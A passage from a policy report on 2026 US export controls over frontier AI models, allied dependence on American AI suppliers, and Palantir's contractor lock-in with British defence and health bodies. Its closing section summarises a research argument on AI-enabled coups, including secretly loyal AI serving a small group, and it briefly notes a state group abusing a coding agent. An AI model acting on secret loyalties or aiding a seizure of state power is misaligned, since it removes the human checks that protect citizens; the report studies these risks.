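| 12 June | Lutnick requires licences | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts a list of organisations for Mythos 5 | Nobody | Approved US organisations, as Anthropic restores them |
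| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both | Nobody until the next day | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores general service | Users worldwide | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", so an organisation on the list could use Mythos 5 but could hardly count on keeping access.

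Foreign users also got back a slightly different product. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks suspicious ones. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also flags harmless coding and debugging work more often. Anthropic developed it in close cooperation with the US government, and its account doesn't mention any foreign government taking part. A programmer in Seoul whose ordinary request now goes to a weaker model is therefore subject to a limit set by an American company and American officials.

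Washington also gained commitments from Anthropic, which promised earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a share of computing power for testing. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was not immediately clear what had persuaded officials to lift the controls. But the known concessions came from the supplier, and Washington asked nothing of the allies it had cut off.

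### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the government require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country.

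Lawyers have a more basic doubt about whether letting someone use a model is an export at all. A user in Paris who types a question receives text from a model running in a data centre, but never receives the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors did not think the department already had it.

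For foreigners inside the United States, the department needed the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a model's reply releases no such technology or code, because it does not reveal how the model works.

The government's best answer is probably that a model can be distilled, meaning that someone sends it an enormous number of questions and trains a new model on the replies. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this, so people with access to a model can evidently copy some of its abilities. The essay replies that this laborious copying looks much like partly reconstructing a program's source code, which programmers write and read, from its object code, which a computer runs. A skilled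 engineer can do that, yet the deemed-export rule covers source code and excludes object code.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He has suggested that a single answer from a model could count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. That would avoid the question of whether anything was released, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick applied the licence requirement to the models themselves and did not name a controlled item that their answers could help develop.

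Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew it a week later, so a court may never have to rule on it.

The legal doubt did not protect foreign users in practice. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it the same evening, as nearly any company would if refusing meant prosecution. The doubt would help Maven's users even less. If the US government ordered Palantir to stop sending updates to NATO, it would not need a novel legal theory about prompts, because sending software from the United States to a server in Europe is an export in the ordinary sense.

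### Requests in place of orders

S&P Global (2026) describes the reversal at the end of June as partial, although Lutnick announced that he was withdrawing the controls on both models. Both descriptions can be right, because the licence requirement had gone but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would get Mythos 5. A European partner still waiting for access then had no licence refusal to appeal.

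OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 without any public order. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government asked it to limit the model to vetted partners. Mayer Brown describes an unnamed developer, almost certainly OpenAI, releasing new models first to partners whose names it had shared with the government. The developer called this a "short-term step". Axios reports that OpenAI also said the government's reviews were unsustainable.

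The process is voluntary on paper. Under an executive order that President Trump issued on 2 June, developers may give the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work out with officials which trusted partners get it early. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside that process. Laboratories that had seen Anthropic lose its best product three days after release would understand what he meant.

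Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic, and said that no such review was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary export licences. Sending a letter instead leaves out diplomats, who are probably the officials most likely to ask how a cut-off would affect an ally. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

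Tech Policy Press calls the result a de facto licensing regime, in which American authorities decide which models are available to everyone and which are restricted to approved users. So far the regime is based on one formal order and several requests, so it is easy to reverse, but allies have no published criteria to meet.

### Ninety percent of the computing power

Washington's decisions would matter less if foreign users could easily switch to a supplier in a third country. But the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, the largest and most capable general-purpose models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite this figure from the Sovereign AI Index, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, published in April 2026. The fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from the same two countries,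 so none are from Mistral, the French company whose model NATO's Maven accepts.

A country's "control" of data centres could mean that they are on its territory or that its companies own them. A data centre that an American company runs in Abu Dhabi is foreign by location but American by ownership. Ownership is the better guide to the risk of a cut-off, because a home government's order binds the company wherever its machines are.

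Keeping a second supplier, as is usually advised, protects a foreign user from the first supplier's home government only if the second answers to a different government. A defence ministry outside the United States that uses both Anthropic and OpenAI is protected if one of them goes bankrupt or changes its terms, but the US government can give orders to both at once. For frontier models, the only other country with comparable resources is China, and a NATO military is unlikely to send its data there.

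### Does dependence make allies coercible?

Woodward and Rogoyski base their case on cyber defence. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company's network, at about £65 an attempt. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model of eighteen months earlier. Defenders can use the same skills to find and fix their own weaknesses, so access to the best models is becoming part of national defence.

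If Washington cuts off a country's access to a frontier model, attackers can still use capable models. Some are free to download, and attackers can abuse others through ordinary accounts, as a Chinese state-sponsored group did in 2025 when it used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The country may therefore have to defend itself against near-frontier attacks with weaker tools. If the supplier's home government can restore access selectively, it can ask for something in return, such as a limit on the country's dealings with China.

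The last step has the least evidence behind it. June's order showed that Washington can cut off allies in an afternoon and restore access to those it chooses, but Washington did not use this power to extract anything from them. The closest example of attaching conditions to access is the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American export terms and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. That looks more like a trade than coercion, since the Emirates gained something new and nobody threatened to remove anything they already had. Once the campus is running on American chips, though, the same terms will be much harder to refuse.

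Dependence also varies with what the user loses. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout June, so a company that used Fable 5 to write software could switch to one of them the next morning and work a little more slowly. Threatening to withdraw a single model like this therefore gives a government little leverage. Ordering every American supplier to cut off access at once would be a strong threat, but it would also do far more harm to the United States.

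A home government's hold over foreign users can drive them to other suppliers. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers and that Chinese open models are a ready alternative. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will avoid American AI for the same reason. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived its own system and China built another, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

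Galileo also shows how slow this punishment is, since it did not offer even initial services until 2016. An official deciding whether to cut off a model this month will probably have left office before an alternative exists, and her government does not directly lose the subscriptions. The prospect of losing customers therefore gives a patient government more reason to hold back than one with an urgent worry.

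American laboratories have a strong reason to argue against cut-offs because they need foreign revenue. They have borrowed heavily and depend on investors' confidence, so losing a large part of their market could do them serious damage. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this but point out that in June the government overrode the company's commercial interest. The order in which the models returned is consistent with revenue having some influence. Fable 5, which has a huge number of paying users, went back on sale worldwide, while Mythos 5 went first to selected American organisations. But Fable 5 also had much stronger safeguards, which alone could explain the difference.

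A country that refuses the best system to avoid being coerced accepts weaker defences today in exchange for protection against coercion that may not happen. Woodward and Rogoyski call the exposure prospective rather than immediate, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failures such as unpatched software and default passwords. For now, a ministry might gain more security by fixing those than by changing its AI supplier. It can also use the best foreign model while it is available and keep a weaker one ready, as long as it has not built its work too closely around the first for the second to take over.

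### What a smaller state can build

Within days of the order, European politicians called for independence. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight, according to Fortune (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* describes the suspension as the "kill switch" made real. The European Commission had presented what it called its answer to this kind of vulnerability on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter.

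How much independence a state can achieve depends on which dependence it is trying to end. It may depend on a single company, on foreign chips and data centres, or on outsiders who handle its data, and ending one of these dependencies can leave the others in place. Woodward and Rogoyski also distinguish training a frontier model, which they think almost no state can do, from running and adapting existing models.

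Their pessimism comes from their estimates of what training requires. A cluster of 100,000 AI processors, the usual unit in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Epoch AI, an AI research group, found that the cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If that trend continued, a state that matched the leaders' spending once and then held its budget steady would be spending about one forty-third as much as they were after three years (3.5 × 3.5 × 3.5 is about 43).

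However, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $100 million in about 27 months, even without better hardware. A state with a tenth of the leaders' budget might therefore build a model roughly two years behind theirs, if it can learn the methods. Learning them is hard because much of the knowledge is held by people inside a few companies.

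Even the European Union, a rich group of countries, is planning on a smaller scale than the United States. Its InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion and to seed four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. Together they would have 400,000 to 500,000, fewer than the roughly 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single American site. European industry also pays about twice the American price for electricity.

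European law would govern the gigafactories, so an American order could not easily shut them down once they were running. But Europe will import the processors. Washington has controlled exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that capped most countries' computing imports. The rule exempted eighteen close allies from the caps and placed near-total restrictions on arms-embargoed countries. The capped group included some other allies. The Trump administration rescinded the rule before its main obligations took effect, but Lutnick used the same underlying law in June.

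National data centres elsewhere have a similar weakness. About 70 percent of the projects in the Sovereign AI Index involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The index concludes that building a data centre to escape American cloud companies mostly moves the dependence to another layer of American technology.

Woodward and Rogoyski roughly estimate the cost of what smaller states can do. The last column of the table shows the dependence that would remain.

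| Project | Within reach of a smaller state? | Rough cost | What it would still depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | No | $1–3 billion for each model by late 2027, besides the data centre | Imported chips and scarce researchers |
| Running existing models on national servers | Yes | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Imported chips, and whoever makes the next model |
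| Adapting open models to national languages and tasks | Yes | Under $10 million a model | The developer of the original |
| Controlling data and auditing systems | Yes | Modest, mostly legal work | Suppliers' willingness to open their systems |
| Testing models and training staff | Yes | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Keeping people whom richer employers want |

Running models at home gives a state the most protection against a sudden cut-off, and many defence budgets could cover the cost. A state could also start with a few essential tasks, such as checking military software for flaws, and keep using foreign services for everything else.

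Some of these costs are easier to share. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. This would spread the expense, but each member would also depend on several partners.

### Open-weight models as a hedge

A state that runs its own AI needs a model, and the most capable downloadable models come largely from China. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. At one byte each, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill the memory of about 15 processors with 192 gigabytes apiece. A single copy therefore needs only a small cluster, though serving a whole ministry would take many copies.

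Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3's cyber abilities that July. One test used 41 recent flaws in the Chrome engine that runs web pages' code. Another used a simulated company network, where getting from entry to full control takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws exploited far enough to run any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
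| Average progress through the network | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Full completions of the network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10, for the strongest |

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall on the browser test, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. A defender who relied on Kimi K3 would probably miss serious flaws that the best closed models find. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A foreign ministry that subscribes to an American model gets it with the safeguards on, and they may block any attempt to find a way into a network. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block such attempts. For this kind of work, the gap between a free Chinese model and the American model an ally can buy may be smaller than the table suggests.

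CEPA writes that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open model. This is true of a copy that a state has already downloaded, because neither Moonshot nor Beijing can recall it. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading at all. The history of encryption partly supports this. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the controls failed because people could copy the software at almost no cost. Users can't copy a model like Mythos 5 in the same way, because its weights stay with the developer, so the argument is strongest for models that companies choose to publish.

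Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing their best future models, perhaps after someone used one to attack Chinese interests. States that had relied on Chinese models would keep their old copies but gradually fall behind. Washington could also object to an ally's using Chinese models, as its terms for the Emirates suggest, and the ally might then have to give up this backup to keep its American service. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are both more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

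### The German objection to Maven

Whichever model a state runs, someone has to connect it to the state's own files. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum objected to Maven because a company's employees would have access to national military data. His objection was about the work of connecting the model, so replacing an American model with a French one would not have resolved it.

His position also has a legal advantage, whether or not he had it in mind. A home government can order a supplier to hand over only what the supplier holds or can reach. If no employee of the company ever has access, an American disclosure order would produce nothing, even if the software is American. Palantir's promise to use security-cleared citizens of the customer's country makes it less likely that an engineer will pass secrets to Washington, but a German engineer at Palantir still works for an American company, which could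 be ordered to hand over whatever that engineer's access lets it reach.

After the refusal, Germany must do the integrator's job itself, and it needs its own staff to keep the software running in a crisis. It still has some exposure to Maven through NATO, because German officers serve in the alliance's headquarters and the intelligence Germany contributes goes to staffs that use the system.

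## Contractors between the state and its own data

Germany will now have to do the integrator's job itself. Besides installing software, an integrator's engineers connect an armed force's databases and sensors, build the screens officers use to work with them, and keep changing both as the officers' needs change. The engineers make choices that the customer may never notice, and the customer comes to depend on the engineers for further changes.

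### What an integrator's engineers do

Much of the contractors' work is converting records from different databases into a common form. One database may record a vehicle as a radar track with a time and a speed, another as a photograph with a grid reference, and a third as a line in an intelligence report. Engineers write rules that turn all three into entries of the same kind, so that an officer can select the vehicle and see everything the force knows about it. Palantir calls the resulting model an ontology. *Land and Expand* (Green, 2026) quotes a 2022 press release in which the company said that users see "objects, properties, and the relationships between them" instead of rows and columns. All 179 sources behind US Central Command's Maven needed such rules, which need repair whenever a source changes its format.

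The rules contain judgments about the world. Suppose an engineer decides that two sightings within 200 metres and five minutes of each other are the same vehicle. The software may then show a convoy of ten lorries, 50 metres apart, as a single lorry. If she tightens the limit to 50 metres, the software will show one lorry as two when two sensors place it 60 metres apart. An intelligence officer could correct the rule if they knew about it, but most users see only the icons on the map.

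Engineers also set permissions. The customer decides the policy, such as a ban on using a certain country's images for targeting, and an engineer turns it into settings. Policies rarely cover every case. This one leaves unclear whether a map made from both restricted and unrestricted images is itself restricted. A careful engineer asks the customer, but an engineer rushing to finish for a general may choose a default without asking.

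The next step is to build the applications. Before Maven can rank aircraft for a strike, for example, somebody has to decide how to weigh a short flight time against a low fuel tank. Customers can do much of this work themselves, as NATO's military staff have, and CSIS describes a tool in Maven for building functions without writing code. The integrator has a greater advantage in the underlying data model, because every application relies on it and few customers have staff who could rebuild it.

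Some of the contractor's engineers work alongside the users. They learn which database is usually a day late, which headquarters ignores the official procedure, and which improvised fix keeps a data feed running. People seldom write such things down, so the government loses this knowledge when the contractor leaves, unless its own engineers have worked there too.

### Choices the customer cannot see

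Economists call this a principal–agent problem. A principal, here the ministry, hires an agent, here the contractor, to act for it. The agent has its own interests, and the principal cannot observe everything the agent knows or does.

An engineer connecting a ministry's database might use an open format that any company could reuse, or a function that exists only in her employer's software. Both connections work on the day of delivery and cost the ministry the same. But if she uses her employer's function, a rival bidding for the next contract years later would have to build the connection again. This can happen without bad faith, since an engineer in a hurry uses the tools she knows.

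A principal usually responds by measuring the agent's work. Under its current agreement with Palantir, the British Ministry of Defence checks every three months whether the platform is available, how fast the company responds to problems, whether it meets programme deadlines and whether it keeps social commitments such as creating jobs. The official notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), lists these indicators, and none of their headings concerns how easily another company could take over. Palantir could score perfectly on all of them while becoming harder for the ministry to replace.

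### How a trial becomes a dependency

Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer stays even on worse terms. The economist Oliver Williamson explained how this can happen even after a fair competition. Several companies may be able to do the job before the contract is signed. The customer then makes relationship-specific investments, which lose much of their value if it changes supplier, such as training staff on one company's software. The losing bidders can no longer compete on equal terms, because switching to one of them would mean losing much of that investment. The winner can use this to demand better terms for itself, which economists call hold-up.

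With an integrator, the investments accumulate in roughly this order:

1. The supplier offers a cheap trial. In 2020 Palantir charged £1 for a trial of its data services during the pandemic, and a £330 million contract with England's National Health Service (NHS) followed in 2023.
2. Its engineers map the customer's data to the company's model. The customer can still export its records, but the links between them and the permission settings may work only in the original software.
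3. Staff learn the screens, build their own applications and rewrite their procedures around them. People who knew the old systems retire or move on.
4. Security officials approve the software for secret data, and allies connect to it. A newcomer would have to go through both processes from the start.
5. The contract expires. Officials compare a working system with a rival's proposal plus the cost of repeating steps two to four, and they renew without a competition.

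A hypothetical example shows why the last step can repeat. Suppose a rival would charge £120 million for a three-year contract, and switching would add a one-off cost of £150 million. The existing supplier could therefore charge up to £270 million. If it charged £260 million, the ministry would save £10 million by staying for one contract. Over three contracts, however, staying would cost £780 million, compared with £510 million for switching at the start. Officials who look at one contract at a time would renew every time and spend an extra £270 million over nine years. This assumes that the rival doesn't raise its price once the ministry depends on it, which Williamson would not have taken for granted.

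### The British contracts

The Ministry of Defence had worked with Palantir for about a decade before it signed a department-wide agreement in 2022, but that year's public notices still show its purchases growing quickly. In February it bought one month of Palantir's services for the Royal Navy for £833,333 (Ministry of Defence, 2022), and then it bought a year for £10 million (Ministry of Defence, 2022). The monthly price is a twelfth of the yearly one, so the Navy was probably buying the same service at the same rate. Neither notice explains what the service was for, and calling the first month a pilot is an inference.

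| Start | Who it covers | Length | Value | How the ministry chose Palantir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Navy | One month | £833,333 | From a list of approved cloud suppliers |
| March 2022 | Navy | One year | £10 million | From the same list |
| December 2022 | Whole ministry | Three years | £75.2 million | Direct award |
| April 2026 | Whole ministry | Three years | £240.6 million | Direct award |

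The 2022 agreement made the software available "at all security classifications", according to the Ministry of Defence (2023). It ended on 30 November 2025, and on 17 December the ministry announced that it would sign a new one without a competition. *UK5* (Ministry of Defence, 2025), a notice that procurement law requires, gives the ministry's reasons. The ministry's data analysis runs on an architecture that only Palantir can license. Another supplier would have to rebuild that architecture and get it approved again for secret data, and the ministry would have to retrain its people. Changing supplier would therefore be costly, weaken the connection to NATO and allied systems, and disrupt current operations.

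The ministry's list consists of relationship-specific investments of the kind Williamson wrote about, and the ministry offered them as the legal ground for not inviting other bids. The law permits this. Defence minister Luke Pollard cited two grounds in a written answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament. One covers cases where switching would cause "disproportionate technical difficulties", and the other requires that no reasonable alternative exist. In a later answer, he attributed the choice to the need to keep critical capabilities running.

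The new agreement runs for the same number of years as the old one but is worth 3.2 times as much, about £80 million a year instead of £25 million. Green, a former government procurement lawyer, points out that the ministry has never explained the increase. The rise looks like hold-up, but it could also reflect more users and more products. Freedman (2026) suggests in *Sovereignty for sale* that Britain's latest defence review, which gives digital warfare a larger role, may partly explain the increase.

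The £75.2 million may also be too low a baseline for the comparison. Fakti's *British government paid Palantir $247 million more than published contracts* cites a Financial Times analysis which found that the ministry published contracts with Palantir worth $128 million in the decade to March 2026 but paid the company $375 million. Part of the gap comes from at least one contract whose details the ministry withheld for national security. If the new agreement replaces some of that unpublished work, the real increase was smaller than threefold. The notices don't give the price per user in either agreement, which would show whether Palantir charged more for the same thing.

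### Data, exit and intellectual property

Pollard, a defence minister, told the Commons in February 2026 that British defence data in Palantir's software stays in the United Kingdom under the ministry's control, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026). UK Defence Journal's *UK says military data remains sovereign under Palantir deal* quotes his assurance that the ministry will own all data "used and developed" in the software, which seems to include analysis results as well as the original records. In another written answer, he said the contract bars Palantir from shutting the system down or changing the ministry's access to its data without consent. This gives the ministry a legal remedy if Palantir breaks these terms, but a court case would take much longer than an outage.

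The ministry could own every record and still be locked in, because it would need Palantir's licence to use the records in the form its staff are used to. The ministry wrote roughly this in its own notice.

Two MPs asked Pollard about a strategy for changing suppliers, but he didn't describe one to either of them. Lauren Sullivan, from his own party, asked whether there was one in case a minister wanted to switch. He replied that the ministry takes lock-in very seriously and that its data is sovereign. When Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, asked again, Pollard said that the ministry keeps all contracts under review and wants more British AI companies to work in defence.

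The 2022 contract did provide for an exit plan on paper, since its table of contents lists a schedule called "Exit Management Plan". Clause 32A refers to that schedule and three others for the ministry's rights to use Palantir's software and project-specific intellectual property. The ministry published the clause but not the schedules. Green infers that whatever plan existed was not good enough to allow a competition in 2025. He is probably right, because a workable plan would have reduced the difficulties that the ministry cited. He also argues that both sides saw the deal from the start as leading to something much longer than three years. As evidence, he quotes a line about the armed forces' "journey" and attributes it to a ministry official. The speaker was Palantir's Guy Williams, according to Cyprus Shipping News, which carried the 2022 press release. The mistake does not undo Green's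 argument, because the ministry's data chief, Caroline Bellamy, called Palantir "a strategic partner" in the same release.

Until the ministry publishes the new agreement, nobody outside government can check its terms, and the assurances about data and shutdown depend on ministers' word. The ministry had 90 days by law to publish the contract or say publicly why it was withholding it. On 12 November 2026, more than seven months after that deadline, the contract had not appeared, and an official blamed an "admin error" (Amin 2026, *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*). The ministry had promised a redacted copy "imminently".

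### The US Army's agreement

The British ministry bought a three-year package, whereas the US Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir, signed in summer 2025, only sets the terms for future orders. According to the Army, the agreement replaced 75 contracts and offers discounts that grow with volume. These discounts save money but also give each office a reason to choose the supplier the others already use.

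The Army is formally freer to leave than the ministry because it can stop ordering. But the practical obstacles are the same as in Britain, and a headquarters that plans its strikes in the software would find it hard to stop buying it.

The Army's announcement covered price and speed, but not who owns the data or how Palantir would hand over to a successor. The starting point on intellectual property was probably the Pentagon's rules at the time, which required officials to buy commercial software under the licence its maker offers the public, unless that licence broke federal law or failed to meet the government's needs. Such a licence normally lets the customer run a program but not rebuild it or give the source code to a competitor. Officials can negotiate for more rights, but they have little leverage when only one company has bid.

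### Two customers on their way out

Lock-in can end. The police of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, bought Palantir's software in 2019, and the state's interior minister, Herbert Reul, used to defend the choice by saying that no alternative existed. Competitors have since appeared, and he has hired the German company Celonis, which charges considerably less and is to finish replacing the system by the end of 2027, according to Eska's *Niemcy odchodzą od systemów Palantira. Tymczasem Polska kupuje go dla armii*. The British ministry would find the same move harder, because unlike a police force it needs NATO's connections and approval for military secrets, but it may have more choice by 2029. Eska also reports that in November 2026 the Munich company Helsing launched a platform for armed forces that searches large amounts of data for military positions.

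The NHS is leaving Palantir more slowly. The government could have ended the contract early in 2027, but ministers concluded that removing the company then would be "too disruptive", according to The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*. The contract will now run until March 2029. The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* reports that the government will start looking for a successor in the second half of 2027 and expects the search to take about 18 months. The government has not said whether Palantir may bid.

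The defence agreement also expires in March 2029. If the ministry needed the same 18 months to choose a supplier, it would have to start by the end of September 2027, and earlier to leave time for moving the data and retraining staff.

### Officials, executives and reserve officers

Palantir's influence on British procurement rules is well documented. In June 2025 the ministry created a council where officials discuss policy with about a dozen of its large suppliers. That September it asked Palantir and five other members to review how it could buy software faster. For *Revealed*, Amin and Geoghegan (2026) obtained the council's papers through freedom of information requests. The papers show that Palantir led the review and that its British head, Louis Mosley, presented the results to Pollard in February 2026. The review cited "too much paperwork" as a problem and made 35 recommendations,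 including that the ministry expand proven contracts without new competitions. By May the ministry had rejected one recommendation and recorded "significant progress" on the rest.

The review's recommendations cannot explain the £240.6 million award, because the ministry signed the contract on 30 December 2025, before receiving them. They could matter more in 2029, when Palantir will have a proven contract and the ministry may have a rule in favour of expanding such contracts. Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption accepts that defence procurement has to become faster, but she thinks independent experts should have advised on it.

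People have also moved from the ministry to the company. Barney Kistruck, the ministry's director of industrial strategy, told the council's first meeting that it would emphasise procurement reform. He left the ministry in August 2025 and joined Palantir nine days later. In the Commons, the Labour MP Jon Trickett said that five or six senior civil servants, or more, had gone to Palantir. An official who makes this move brings legitimate experience of how the department makes decisions, which also gives the company an advantage over other bidders.

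None of this shows that anyone who moved influenced the award. Pollard said that no minister or former official with prior links to Palantir took part in it, and that the ministry can bar departing staff from lobbying or advising on current deals. His denial does not address whether officials still in post may treat a company leniently because it could employ them later, which documents could not easily prove or disprove.

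The suspicion about Peter Mandelson is weaker still. In February 2025, when he was Britain's ambassador in Washington, he and the prime minister met Palantir. The company was a client of Global Counsel, a lobbying firm in which Mandelson held shares. An MP told the Commons that the Cabinet Office had confirmed that no minutes exist (Westminster Brief's *Point of Order*, 2026). Pollard says that Mandelson had no influence and that the defence secretary took the decision alone. According to Pollard's answer of 27 February, officials mentioned the coming agreement in a briefing to the defence secretary before he met Palantir's chief executive in September 2025, but the two men did not discuss it. Such claims are impossible to check without minutes, but the lack of minutes is not evidence that anyone did a favour.

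In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve: Shyam Sankar and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta; Kevin Weil of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI. They advise the Army part time in a unit called Detachment 201 and did not have to give up their jobs. The Army reportedly said it would keep them away from projects that could benefit them or their companies.

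Palantir's enterprise agreement followed about seven weeks later. An agreement that replaces 75 contracts takes months to prepare, so work on it almost certainly began before Sankar was commissioned, although the timing looks bad. But the Army's safeguard has a gap. An adviser who stays out of every project involving his employer can still recommend that the Army buy more commercial software and buy it faster, which would benefit Palantir as much as any company.

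### The contractors' reply

In January 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry announced a secure platform, created with Palantir and others, where developers can train AI models on battlefield data, at first to detect and intercept aerial threats. IBTimes UK's *Palantir News* reports that Palantir, in an exchange about Ukraine, told Al Jazeera that "Customers own and control their data" and that it never uses or keeps the data for its own purposes. Elke Schwarz, a lecturer at Queen Mary University of London, objects that a company can benefit from processing data it does not own or keep. Both claims can be true, because an engineer who has spent a year finding out why a model mistakes decoys for missile launchers will do better work for the next customer, even if every image stays in Kyiv. The terms of Ukraine's arrangement are not public.

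Mosley's claim that customers can run the software without Palantir is harder to reconcile with the British notice, in which the ministry wrote that only Palantir has "the design familiarity and technical expertise to fully support" its system. Perhaps the ministry's staff can run the system day to day but could not redesign it or repair a serious fault. If so, the ministry could operate without Palantir for a while, but Mosley's claim would be true only of routine work.

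The contractors' best argument is speed. NATO had Maven six months after stating what it needed, and few governments build anything comparable in that time. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, wrote that the Pentagon lagged far behind companies in adopting AI. He attributed much of its difficulty in attracting AI companies to its contract law and buying procedures. A state that refuses an integrator may therefore spend years without a working system, and in wartime that delay could lead to more deaths than dependence on the integrator would.

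But fast delivery does not guarantee a useful product. NHS England counted 139 hospital trusts as "live" on Palantir's platform in June 2026, but 52 of them used none of its applications, according to an official cited by The Week. The statistics regulator found that NHS England did not have enough evidence to claim that the platform had improved performance. Maven's users are far more active, so the argument for fast delivery is stronger for the armed forces than for hospitals.

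### Whose power the integrator increases

Freedman contrasts Palantir with older British contractors such as Capita and Serco, which needed the government's business to survive. The state could step in if such a contractor failed, as it did when Carillion collapsed in 2018. Palantir earns a growing share of its revenue in the United States, and Freedman thinks nobody else can support the systems it has built for the ministry and the NHS, so on this account the contractor holds power over the state.

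Most of Palantir's power as an integrator concerns its own commercial position. It can influence its price, the length of its contracts and the rules for choosing its successor. No public evidence shows that it has used its role to decide whom an army attacks or what policy a ministry adopts. Trying to do so would be risky, because Palantir depends on officials' goodwill for its next contract and on security clearances that governments can withdraw.

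An integrator also gives more power to the officials who direct it. Before it arrives, a minister who wants to combine two departments' records has to persuade the people in charge of each, who may refuse or ask why. Afterwards, one administrator can connect the records by changing a permission. The work also takes fewer people, as it did in the US Army's exercises with Maven. Whoever directs the integrator can therefore do more with the consent of fewer colleagues, even if the contractor obeys every instruction and never raises its price.

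Each kind of power makes the other harder to reduce. An official who has gained this reach has little reason to spend money on leaving the company that provides it, and the company has little reason to question the official who renews its contract. A Palantir engineer asked to connect a new set of records may be the first person outside the minister's office to learn of the request, but it comes from her employer's customer.

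## From control of a platform to seizure of state power

A minister who wants to connect new records to a platform still needs an engineer to do it, and the engineer can refuse, ask for the order in writing or tell a newspaper. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do the work of such people, and that a small group, or even one person, could then seize control of a state. They think this could happen in established democracies too.

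Coups take two main forms. In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government abruptly. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on his power one by one, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. In Filan's podcast *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives Venezuela as the clearest case of an executive coup. It was a healthy democracy in the mid-20th century and was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Mature democracies hardly ever have military coups, but he thinks they are less secure against executive coups.

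The argument has five steps:

1. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and workers, and any of these people can refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do their work instead.
3. Somebody could make that AI loyal to a few people, either openly or in secret.
4. Those few could also have much better AI than anyone else.
5. Courts, legislatures and other checks may not react in time.

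The paper derives three risk factors from these steps: AI that openly obeys one leader (singular loyalty), AI that does so secretly (secret loyalty), and exclusive access to the most capable systems. Its main concern is heads of state, senior military officials and the leaders of frontier AI companies.

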